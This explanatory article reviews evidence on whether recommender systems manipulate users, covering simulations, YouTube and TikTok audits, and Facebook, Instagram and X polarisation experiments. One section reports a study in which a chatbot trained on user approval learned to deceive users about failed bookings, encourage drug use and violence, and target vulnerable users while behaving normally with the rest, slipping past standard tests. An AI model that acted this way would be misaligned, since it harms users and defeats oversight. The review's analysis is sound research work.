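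Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on studies of polarisation on social media, that posts from the opposing side made users keener on their own side. The system learned to exploit this. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out what they liked, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing posts they were unlikely to click, and the second half showing them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not do this with centrists, because nothing it showed them would have this effect.

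A crude alternative earned about as much reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that training kept arriving at the tampering strategy when a mostly harmless one earned nearly as much. I find this partly reassuring, because it suggests that ruling out tampering would have reduced the reward only slightly in this setting. Kasirzadeh and Evans also used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. A neural network choosing among millions of posts has no such guarantee and might never find the tampering strategy.

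### How far ahead do working feeds look?

X's published formula, described in the first section, adds up predictions of how a user will respond to a post, so it mostly accounts for short-term effects. Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have described systems that account for longer-term effects, though some cover a shorter period than the terminology suggests.

Kuaishou's main feed has more than 400 million daily users. *SWIM* (2026) describes a method that scores about 70 possible lists of videos for a user and picks the best, so its horizon is a single list. The company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning and handled a quarter of all requests, but this doesn't establish that the system plans ahead. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team largely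 from Kuaishou and a Chinese university, uses reinforcement learning to improve only the choice of the next item, with rewards from a separate, frozen model.

Pinterest staff have tested a recommender that does plan. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained it to maximise total reward over a session, meaning one continuous visit. They used simulated users, whose responses were generated by the existing short-sighted model. In a live test on a video platform, the number of videos people watched for over ten seconds rose by 15.81%. During each simulated session, the description of the user's general interests stayed fixed and only the record of recent videos changed. The system could therefore learn that one video puts people in the mood for another, but not that videos change people's tastes over several weeks. Ben Ayed and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning "remains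 scarce" in recommenders of this size.

A simpler approach is more common in Pinterest's current work. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, train ordinary predictors on what users do later in the session, as in the invented example above, without any planning. Pinterest now uses this method in its home feed, search, related pins and notifications. In one home-feed test, it raised the number of weekly users by 0.1%. The engineers call the trail from one pin to the next a "rabbit hole" and consider a deeper one a good sign because people who go deeper tend to return sooner, though they acknowledge that this is a correlation.

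Other tests reach further ahead:

- *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, of a model that predicts whether people will come back to pins they saved. Clicks on revisited pins rose by 0.95–1.42%.
- *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents a method for rewards that take weeks to arrive. It uses early signs to estimate the eventual reward, and its developers tried it in a recommender with hundreds of millions of users.
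- *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to build lasting relationships between viewers and creators. Revenue on its live-streaming feed rose by 38.64%. On the short-video feed, where a fifth of users got the new system, weekly retention rose by 0.021%.

So some large feeds do have horizons long enough that Russell's argument could apply to them. But the tests measured watching, returning and spending, and any of these could rise because the system changed people's tastes or because it served their existing tastes better.

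No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a recommender on a real platform has learned to manipulate its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) probably comes closest. It reports a large randomised field experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from their behaviour, and the platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. A recommender can evidently turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting change in the feed, but here the platform caused the initial change and the recommender only adapted to it.

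A direct test would randomly assign users to a short-sighted or a far-sighted ranker and look for a preference shift using the method described in the last section. Researchers would also have to check whether the far-sighted ranker showed posts that drew fewer clicks at first but made later posts more appealing. Without that check, a difference in tastes would be evidence of influence but not of a learned strategy. Experiments that measure changes in political attitudes on X, covered in a later section, have the same limitation.

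### Chatbots trained on users' approval

More direct evidence comes from a related kind of system. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users, using other language models to simulate the users. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users who said they wanted to use drugs or be violent, and it told users that failed bookings had gone through.

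In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful answers. Even when these were just 2% of all users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed this targeting. Similar targeting in a feed would be hard to catch with a test that reports averages.

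Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that another language model flagged as problematic worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Most of this differs from what Russell described. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot had no later reward to gain by changing anyone. It told people what they wanted to hear. The closest match is a set of two-turn conversations in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to steer people towards it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. The finding about targeting is probably more relevant to feeds, because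 a recommender knows far more about each user than the chatbot did.

### Which changes count as manipulation?

The usual objection to Russell is that most ranking is short-sighted. That still seems fair for most feeds, but horizons are getting longer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a theoretical paper with toy examples, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that both long and short horizons can cause problems. A longer horizon gives a system time to change people and benefit from it. They prove that, in a simple class of models where the change is permanent, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to change people if the changed ones yield more reward on average. But a short horizon favours clickbait, which gets clicks at first but later loses users' trust. This was one reason YouTube looked into longer horizons.

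A different objection, raised in the forum post, is that any gain from making people more predictable would be too small to distinguish from noise, and small compared with the gain from showing them what they already like. Noise is less of a problem for a company that can detect a 0.021% change in retention, but that figure is an average over a huge number of people. To tamper with users in the way Kasirzadeh and Evans describe, a system would have to learn which posts changed which people, and Wang and colleagues say that even connecting a user's return to earlier recommendations is difficult. This makes crude strategies that work on large groups more plausible than plans tailored to one person.

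Users may also resist. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who deliberately avoid some content and whose opinions drift back to where they started. In the invented example, the taste-changing video stops being worthwhile if the second-round chance of a click falls from 0.9 to below 0.8, so even a modest drift back could remove the incentive to show it.

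The hardest objection to answer is that tastes always change, often for good reasons. Calling a change manipulation requires some idea of what legitimate change would have looked like. The baseline in the 2022 paper is random recommendations, which is workable in a simulation but an odd picture of life without a recommender. A chronological feed, or no app at all, would be just as defensible a baseline and could lead to a different answer.

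The 2024 paper illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each one after that, so over three or more steps it scores higher by converting him. Most people would favor the original Bob's preferences, but the same scores could describe a change most people would welcome, so the scores alone don't determine which Bob's preferences to follow.

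Giving the original self the final say doesn't work either. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that kept serving his original ambition would keep him miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system that can influence people, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious goal allows a change only if every version of the person would prefer the result to what would happen if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, the system could only do nothing.

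Pinterest trains its home feed to widen what people want, partly so that they keep coming back. The training gives double weight to pins that a user engages with outside their established interests. In a test, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Whether this counts as manipulation depends less on the training method than on what the new interests are and whether users are glad to have them, which the test didn't measure.

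Krueger and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of removing a system's incentive to change people. They usually prefer this to rewarding the system for keeping people the same, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Removing the incentive avoids having to decide which preferences are legitimate, but it doesn't prevent the changes that a recommender causes by accident.

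## Do real feeds pull users into narrower or more extreme content?

The best field evidence of a feedback loop on a working platform comes from a campaign to get people to go to bed.

### The sleep reminders

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, studies the temporary campaign for social good mentioned in the last section. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform slightly raised the scores of these clips for a random 10% of users, but only between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The boost stopped once one reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so it changed at most one video for someone who typically gets about 400 a day.

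The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the other 90%. In the campaign week, the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. These averages include many people who never got a reminder. Only 18.5% of the boosted group got one, while 2.3% of the control group got one without the boost. Among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, the estimated rise in late-night use was 93%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment on another platform.

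The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. By the researchers' weekly estimates, late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week and 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo, Yao and Zhang think the campaign gave the recommender data on demand it had been missing. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them. Those people had few chances to reveal their interest, so the recommender could have kept underestimating it indefinitely. The boost showed them a celebrity, they watched, and the next update used that data. The campaign worked as exploration, though nobody had planned it for that purpose, and it made the feed better at keeping people awake.

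Several tests support this account. The boost made no difference to users who never opened the app in the small hours. It also made no difference to live-stream viewing, which the video ranking doesn't control, so the reminders probably didn't just make people fonder of the app. The mix of recommended videos also changed, and stayed changed for the following eight weeks. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos tended to gain. For example, the share of games videos rose by 3.9% of its previous level, while the share of book videos fell by 2.4%.

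People became more likely to watch the videos the feed offered them in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. The researchers also considered whether the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities, but then the increase should have appeared mainly in celebrity videos and similar ones. The pattern fits a system that had become better at choosing videos within each category.

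Other results are less convincing. The researchers expected the feeds of people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos to change most. The estimated change is largest for that group, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. Celebrity videos also gained less than games did, which is odd if the unmet demand was for celebrities. Perhaps people who stay up later simply watch more of whatever is popular at 3 a.m. A cleaner test would have excluded the campaign week from the training data for half of the boosted users. If the effect had vanished at once for that half, retraining would have been the cause.

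Even if the explanation is right, this feedback loop is not a runaway one, because the gap between the two groups shrank instead of growing with each update. Part of the shrinkage could come from changes in control users' feeds, since the platform trains one system on everybody's behaviour and some of what it learned from boosted users may have affected what control users saw. The researchers expect this leakage to be small because only a tenth of users got the boost. They did not test whether anyone's videos became more extreme. Most of the evidence on that question is about politics on YouTube.

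### Following YouTube's recommendations

Many of the YouTube studies are sock-puppet audits, in which researchers run artificial accounts and record what the feed shows them. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 such accounts in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. To sort the videos, the team scored each one from −1 (left) to +1 (right), based on which well-known partisans were followed by people who had shared it on Twitter.

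After this training, the researchers recorded each puppet's YouTube homepage. The top recommendation was a very-left video for 58% of the very-left puppets and a very-right video for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Videos from the other side made up 16% of top recommendations for the very-left puppets and 8% for the very-right ones. So YouTube tailored its political recommendations to what a puppet had watched, though not completely.

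Next, each puppet started from a random video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row. The very-right videos that very-right puppets watched became barely more extreme, with the average score going from 0.77 to 0.79. On the very left, the average went from −0.75 to −0.79. These averages cover only videos already classed as very right or very left, so they would miss an increase in the share of such videos, which Haroon and colleagues measured separately. For very-right puppets, the share of very-right recommendations jumped to 1.7 times its starting level after one step and stood at 1.3 times after 20. They interpreted the overall pattern as a sign of further increases, but in a runaway loop the share should keep rising rather than jump and then partly fall back. Very-left puppets saw no lasting rise.

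The team also checked recommendations against earlier researchers' lists of conspiracy, extremist and otherwise "problematic" channels, none of which had featured in the training. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. The share then fell, possibly because the lists cover fewer of the channels that turn up late in a trail. Overall, 36.1% of puppets were recommended at least one such channel, including 40% of the very-right puppets and 32% of the centrist ones. This figure is much higher than the share of recommendations because each puppet received about 80 of them. The lists are broad, and include socialists and religious conservatives as well as followers of QAnon, the American conspiracy theory.

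The main weakness of the audit, which Haroon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the puppets always watched the next recommended video. The results describe what would happen to someone who did the same, which few people do.

### Letting people choose

*Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters with 1,639 American YouTube users recruited in autumn 2020. They logged in to their own accounts so that the recommendations reflected their real histories, and each started from one of 24 assigned videos. Some then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the second one.

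Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other people when they could choose what to click, but not when they followed the fixed rules. This suggests that the mild echo chambers in the study came mostly from people's choices during the session, even though the recommender had years of their viewing history.

With or without choice, the politics of the current video strongly predicted the politics of the next recommendations. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole", a much weaker idea than the one people fear, since it includes a moderate video leading to another moderate video. Only the last two videos had much effect on what was recommended next. On average, recommendations narrowed as people kept watching, but towards moderately conservative videos rather than extreme ones, and this was true even for Democrats.

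A few users were exceptions to the average. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* covers an earlier version of the study with 527 users, in which the researchers inspected every participant's path. They found 14 people, about 3%, whose recommendations had become both narrow and more extreme than 95% of all those in the study. On YouTube, 3% of users is a lot of people, but a few paths would probably have ended up there by chance, so the algorithm's own contribution could be smaller. The same article suggests that the conservative drift might occur because the algorithm favours conservative videos or because YouTube's library contains more of them.

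One session of clicking is also too short to reveal a feedback loop that develops over weeks of retraining. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 Americans for longer, using a browser extension that recorded what they watched on YouTube and what YouTube recommended to them. Half of the participants stayed in the study for at least 133 days in the second half of 2020.

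Very few people watched much fringe material. Only 6.1% of participants saw any video from a channel experts had classed as extremist, and 15.4% saw one from an "alternative" channel, a milder category. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. The heaviest viewers tended to have expressed hostility to women in a survey two years earlier.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, which they defined by four conditions. The table shows how many cases remained as they added each condition.

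| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It came from a more extreme type of channel than the video before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

By this count, about one visit in 10,000 led into a rabbit hole. Most fringe viewing came from people who had subscribed to fringe channels. Subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of such channels, and the equivalent figure for extremist channels was 85%. About half of all visits to fringe videos came from outside YouTube, such as from links on other social networks, which is not much higher than the 42% for mainstream news videos.

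Chen and colleagues call their count a lower bound. It leaves out viewing on phones, and it treats subscribing as proof that someone already wanted the material. Someone who found extremist channels through a recommendation in 2018 and subscribed would count as a willing viewer in 2020. Extremist videos also made up 41% of the recommendations shown beside other extremist videos.

All of these studies describe YouTube's recommender after the company changed it in 2019 to promote less "borderline" material, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. They therefore can't show whether the alarming stories from before the change were wrong. YouTube says the change halved the time people spent watching borderline videos through recommendations. If that figure is right, it is evidence that a company can substantially reduce how much of a certain kind of material people watch through its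 recommendations.

### Recommendations or demand?

Puppet accounts that follow recommendations encounter more fringe videos as they go, while real people mostly reach such videos in other ways. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) asked why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it doesn't drive people to watch it.

Real users may turn down most of the extreme videos they are recommended. Suppose a list of 20 recommendations contains three far-right videos, and a centrist user is a tenth as likely to pick each of them as each of the other 17. An automated test account choosing at random would pick a far-right video 15% of the time, while the centrist would pick one about 1.7% of the time (0.3 out of 17.3). A recommender that learned from the centrist's choices would be unlikely to keep offering them.

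The researchers built a simulation along these lines, with 600 users and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. The recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched. Far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. When simulated users chose at random, as a puppet might, the system recommended more and more videos from both extremes. For a user who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps.

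When users followed their tastes instead, the recommender slightly suppressed extreme videos on average. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured this by comparing how much of a topic users watched with how much they would have watched if they had picked freely from the whole catalogue. The recommender suppressed extreme videos because they were niche, and it would do the same to videos on other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry.

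Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe their model as something like an existence proof. It shows that the two sets of findings can fit together, but not that the model gives the actual reason they do. They tried only one set of parameters, and they assumed that users' tastes never change, which leaves out what many critics worry about most. If watching one far-right video makes the next a little more appealing, the 1.7% in the example is only the starting figure.

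A later study, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), looked for the same effect on YouTube itself by giving bots the viewing histories of real people. It used 125 histories from a large American panel, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same viewing history for all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead, with one choosing the "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

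On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. It was also larger for homepage recommendations than for the sidebar, and it didn't grow or shrink over time. Results were similar with far-left histories.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing habits. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, and they persisted longer for bots with a longer far-right history. So the feedback loop could be reversed, at least for someone who kept to their new viewing habits.

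Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. Their comparison supports a narrower claim. The bots copied the viewing histories of real people who also saw YouTube's recommendations, and the recommender had presumably suggested some of the videos those people watched. The experiment therefore compares a person and a recommender together with the recommender alone. It included nobody who watched YouTube without recommendations, and it doesn't show how the heavy viewers acquired their tastes.

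Supporters of the demand explanation can also point to earlier work by Hosseinmardi and other researchers, summarised in the University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*. It found a strong correlation between people's political tastes on YouTube and on the rest of the web. If YouTube were creating the taste for radical material, people should watch more of it there than they look for elsewhere. The correlation is reasonable evidence against a large effect specific to YouTube, but weaker evidence that YouTube has no effect, because someone who acquires a taste there can take it to other sites.

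Viewing histories record what people clicked on but not what they turned down, so they can't separate the recommender's choices from the user's. Puppet accounts show what the recommender offers, but researchers have to make up the clicks. Studies that track real, logged-in users through a browser extension come closest to recording both offers and real clicks, but these users are hard to recruit, especially those who watch a lot of extremist videos. Even then, a record of offers and clicks can't establish whether the offers changed what people wanted.

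To find out, researchers have to vary the recommendations themselves. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos. They gave some people politically balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, to imitate a filter bubble or a rabbit hole. Over more than 130,000 recommendations, they measured what people chose to watch and what they thought about policy afterwards, and found limited effects on opinion. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a slanted feed greatly changes people's opinions in one sitting, but the exposure was too brief to rule out a slow drift over months.

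Since 2019, YouTube's recommendations appear to have kept supplying extreme videos to people who already watch them, but not to have routinely drawn ordinary viewers to the extremes. It is still unclear how they affect the few people in between, who have some interest and might or might not be drawn further in. Averages and tests using bots with fixed habits provide little evidence about this group.

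### TikTok

The YouTube findings may not carry over to TikTok. The amplification paradox depends on people looking at a list of videos and declining most of them. On short-video apps, each recommended video fills the screen and starts playing, so people see at least a few seconds of it before they can swipe it away. Swiping still gives the system some feedback.

Amnesty International published two large studies of TikTok, in 2023 and 2025, on children who engage with videos about mental health. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes them from Amnesty's side. In some of Amnesty's tests, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour, including some about suicidal thoughts. TikTok has repeatedly disputed such findings and points to its content rules and user controls. In November 2026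 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against the company over rabbit holes, which the section on European law covers.

The audits show how quickly the feed can respond when someone takes an interest in sad videos, but not how many teenagers this happens to. When researchers have an account keep engaging with one theme, they build in the steady interest that caused the runaway effect in the second section's swimming example. A real teenager might keep watching, or might get bored or upset and swipe on. Artificial accounts can't show which would happen, and that is crucial to knowing whether real users fall into rabbit holes.

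Other audits suggest that the effect also depends on the topic. Pecher, Bindas and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, found that TikTok's recommendations strongly reinforced an interest in American politics but moved accounts away from topics associated with misinformation. Feedback loops on the same platform can evidently strengthen one interest and weaken another, perhaps because the company intervenes in some topics and not in others. An audit of one topic therefore can't show how the whole feed behaves.

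The most detailed public description of a real person's TikTok feed comes from TikTok itself. In 2023, its staff reviewed the account of a 16-year-old boy from New York State who had died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok handed over the review in a lawsuit, and a court sealed it, but Bloomberg Businessweek reported its contents in August 2026.

TikTok had developed a safeguard to break up runs of similar, potentially harmful videos. Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* that the company switched it off for 10% of its American users, or roughly 15 million people, to create a control group, which included minors. The boy was randomly assigned to this group on 25 January 2022 and died within a month. According to the review, the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". The review describes the decision as a balance between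 safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily users and other core metrics.

In a letter to TikTok published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal cited Bloomberg's reporting on a boy who viewed 7,563 videos in the last two weeks of his life, or about 540 a day. According to a review of the videos, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and nearly 10% broke TikTok's policies. The Record's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* identifies those policies as the rules against normalising suicide or self-harm.

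TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", especially teenagers, and that its thoughts were with any family that had suffered such a loss. It said it continued to invest in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. Removing such content would help with the 10% more than the 73%, since most of the sad videos apparently broke no rule and the harm people fear comes from seeing so many of them together.

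The review is strong evidence that a real feed can become dominated by one distressing theme. It also shows that TikTok considered this enough of a risk to build a safeguard against it. But it can't establish that the feed caused the boy's death, or even that his feed looked as it did because the safeguard was missing. He may already have been in distress and lingered on videos that matched his mood, in which case his distress and the feed could have reinforced each other. Blackburn says that he had been a happy boy with no mental health problems, but one person's history can't show what would have happened with the safeguard on. It might have removed most of those videos or hardly any. The 73% is also hard to interpret without the same figure for other teenagers, because "personal struggles" could cover a lot.

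His place in the control group doesn't settle it either, because among 15 million people, some will die by suicide in any given month, whatever their feeds contain. A difference between the control group and everyone else would count as evidence. This case differs from all the audits because TikTok assigned people at random, on a real feed, in numbers that no outside researcher could match. Comparing the groups would show whether the safeguard reduced long runs of sad videos, by how much, and whether people whose feeds had narrowed kept watching or turned away. Blackburn and Blumenthal asked for the complete results, including any differences between the groups, and gave TikTok until 1 September 2026 to reply.

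## Do feed algorithms change political views?

Researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of users and then surveyed their political views. The largest of these experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, found no detectable change in attitudes. A later experiment on X found that switching the algorithm on moved some opinions to the right, and that switching it off did not move them back.

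Most of the experiments measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They often convert the results into standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

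### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of these users a chronological feed for three months. There were about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

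Participants given the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those who kept the ranked feed. They spent 37% more time there each day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the ranked-feed group, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics. Some of the difference went to TikTok and YouTube, which also have ranked feeds.

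The content of Facebook feeds also changed, though not always for the better, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

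A chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is a blunt test of the echo chamber theory. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the theory more directly. For three months, they ranked all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower in users' feeds, whether or not the posts were political. The final sample had 23,377 people. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group, or 92 posts a day instead of 143. Posts from the other side filled part of the gap, but sources with no clear leaning filled more of it.

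Nyhan and colleagues then compared the groups on eight political measures, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They found no significant effect on any of them, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. They also ran 272 tests for effects in particular kinds of people, such as those with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

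In one of their less noticed results, the treated users were more likely than the control group to engage with a like-minded post when they saw one, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. They engaged more readily with like-minded posts as these became scarcer in their feeds, a pattern that makes a feedback loop settle rather than run away. Users may have grown bored with what they saw more often, or Facebook's ranking may have let through the most appealing like-minded posts and filled the remaining space with weaker material from elsewhere.

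Some people are suspicious of these findings because Meta was involved. The lead academics took no money from the company, had the final say over the text, and published their analysis plans before they had the data. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who monitored the project, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

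### Emergency measures and small effects

Facebook's ranking also changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, even though they used the ranked feed as their point of comparison. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

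Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have had about 22% less without them, roughly half the measured difference. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the public doesn't know when most of the changes took effect.

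Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That answers the general point, but a reader would still have assumed that the comparison feed was Facebook's normal one. The criticism is mainly about exposure to misinformation, but it also somewhat weakens the null result on attitudes, because for part of the study the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious algorithm.

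The experiments could also have missed effects large enough to matter. Cunningham (2023), in a commentary on the Facebook results, notes that the margin of error on affective polarisation was about 0.03 standard deviations either way. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 a year, so the experiments could not reliably have detected a change as large as the average annual rise. Participants had also been using the altered feeds for only about six weeks, on average, when they answered the survey questions.

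### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiments had already been using the ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, working independently of X, tested the effects of switching the ranked feed both on and off (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each one to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

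At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created four groups:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
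| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's policy priorities 4.7 percentage points towards issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. It also moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on Gauthier and colleagues' index, which combines all the questions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

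The positive result comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. Its margin of error is wide, and the true shift in the index could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21. The null result comes from a group three times as large, where an equal and opposite shift would have been easy to detect, so sample size is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

This result could still come from differences between the users. X users have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to adjust for these differences and got similar results, but they could not rule out traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. They describe the effect as one of "initial exposure" to the algorithm. That description may be too strong, since many of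 these users had probably tried the algorithmic feed, which is the default, before they turned it off.

### Why the change lasted

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed will keep seeing posts from those accounts, because that feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows.

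The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds that people would have seen at the end of the study. The feeds of users who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had stayed chronological throughout. Switching the algorithm off made no comparable difference. This would explain the Meta results too, because people who had used Facebook's ranking for years would already be following the accounts it promoted. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because it comes only from people who shared their X handles or installed a browser extension. Only 556 of the users who began on the chronological feed provided data on the accounts they followed.

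This mechanism contains a feedback loop. The algorithm shows someone an activist's post, and the person follows the activist and then sees more posts like it. If the loop ran away, those posts would lead people to follow more and more activists, and they would keep moving to the right for as long as they used the algorithm.

The switch-off part of the experiment is a fair test of whether the algorithm was still making its existing users more conservative. A random half of them kept the algorithmic feed for another seven weeks, while the rest left it. Those who kept it did not end up more conservative than those who left, either in their attitudes or in the accounts they followed.

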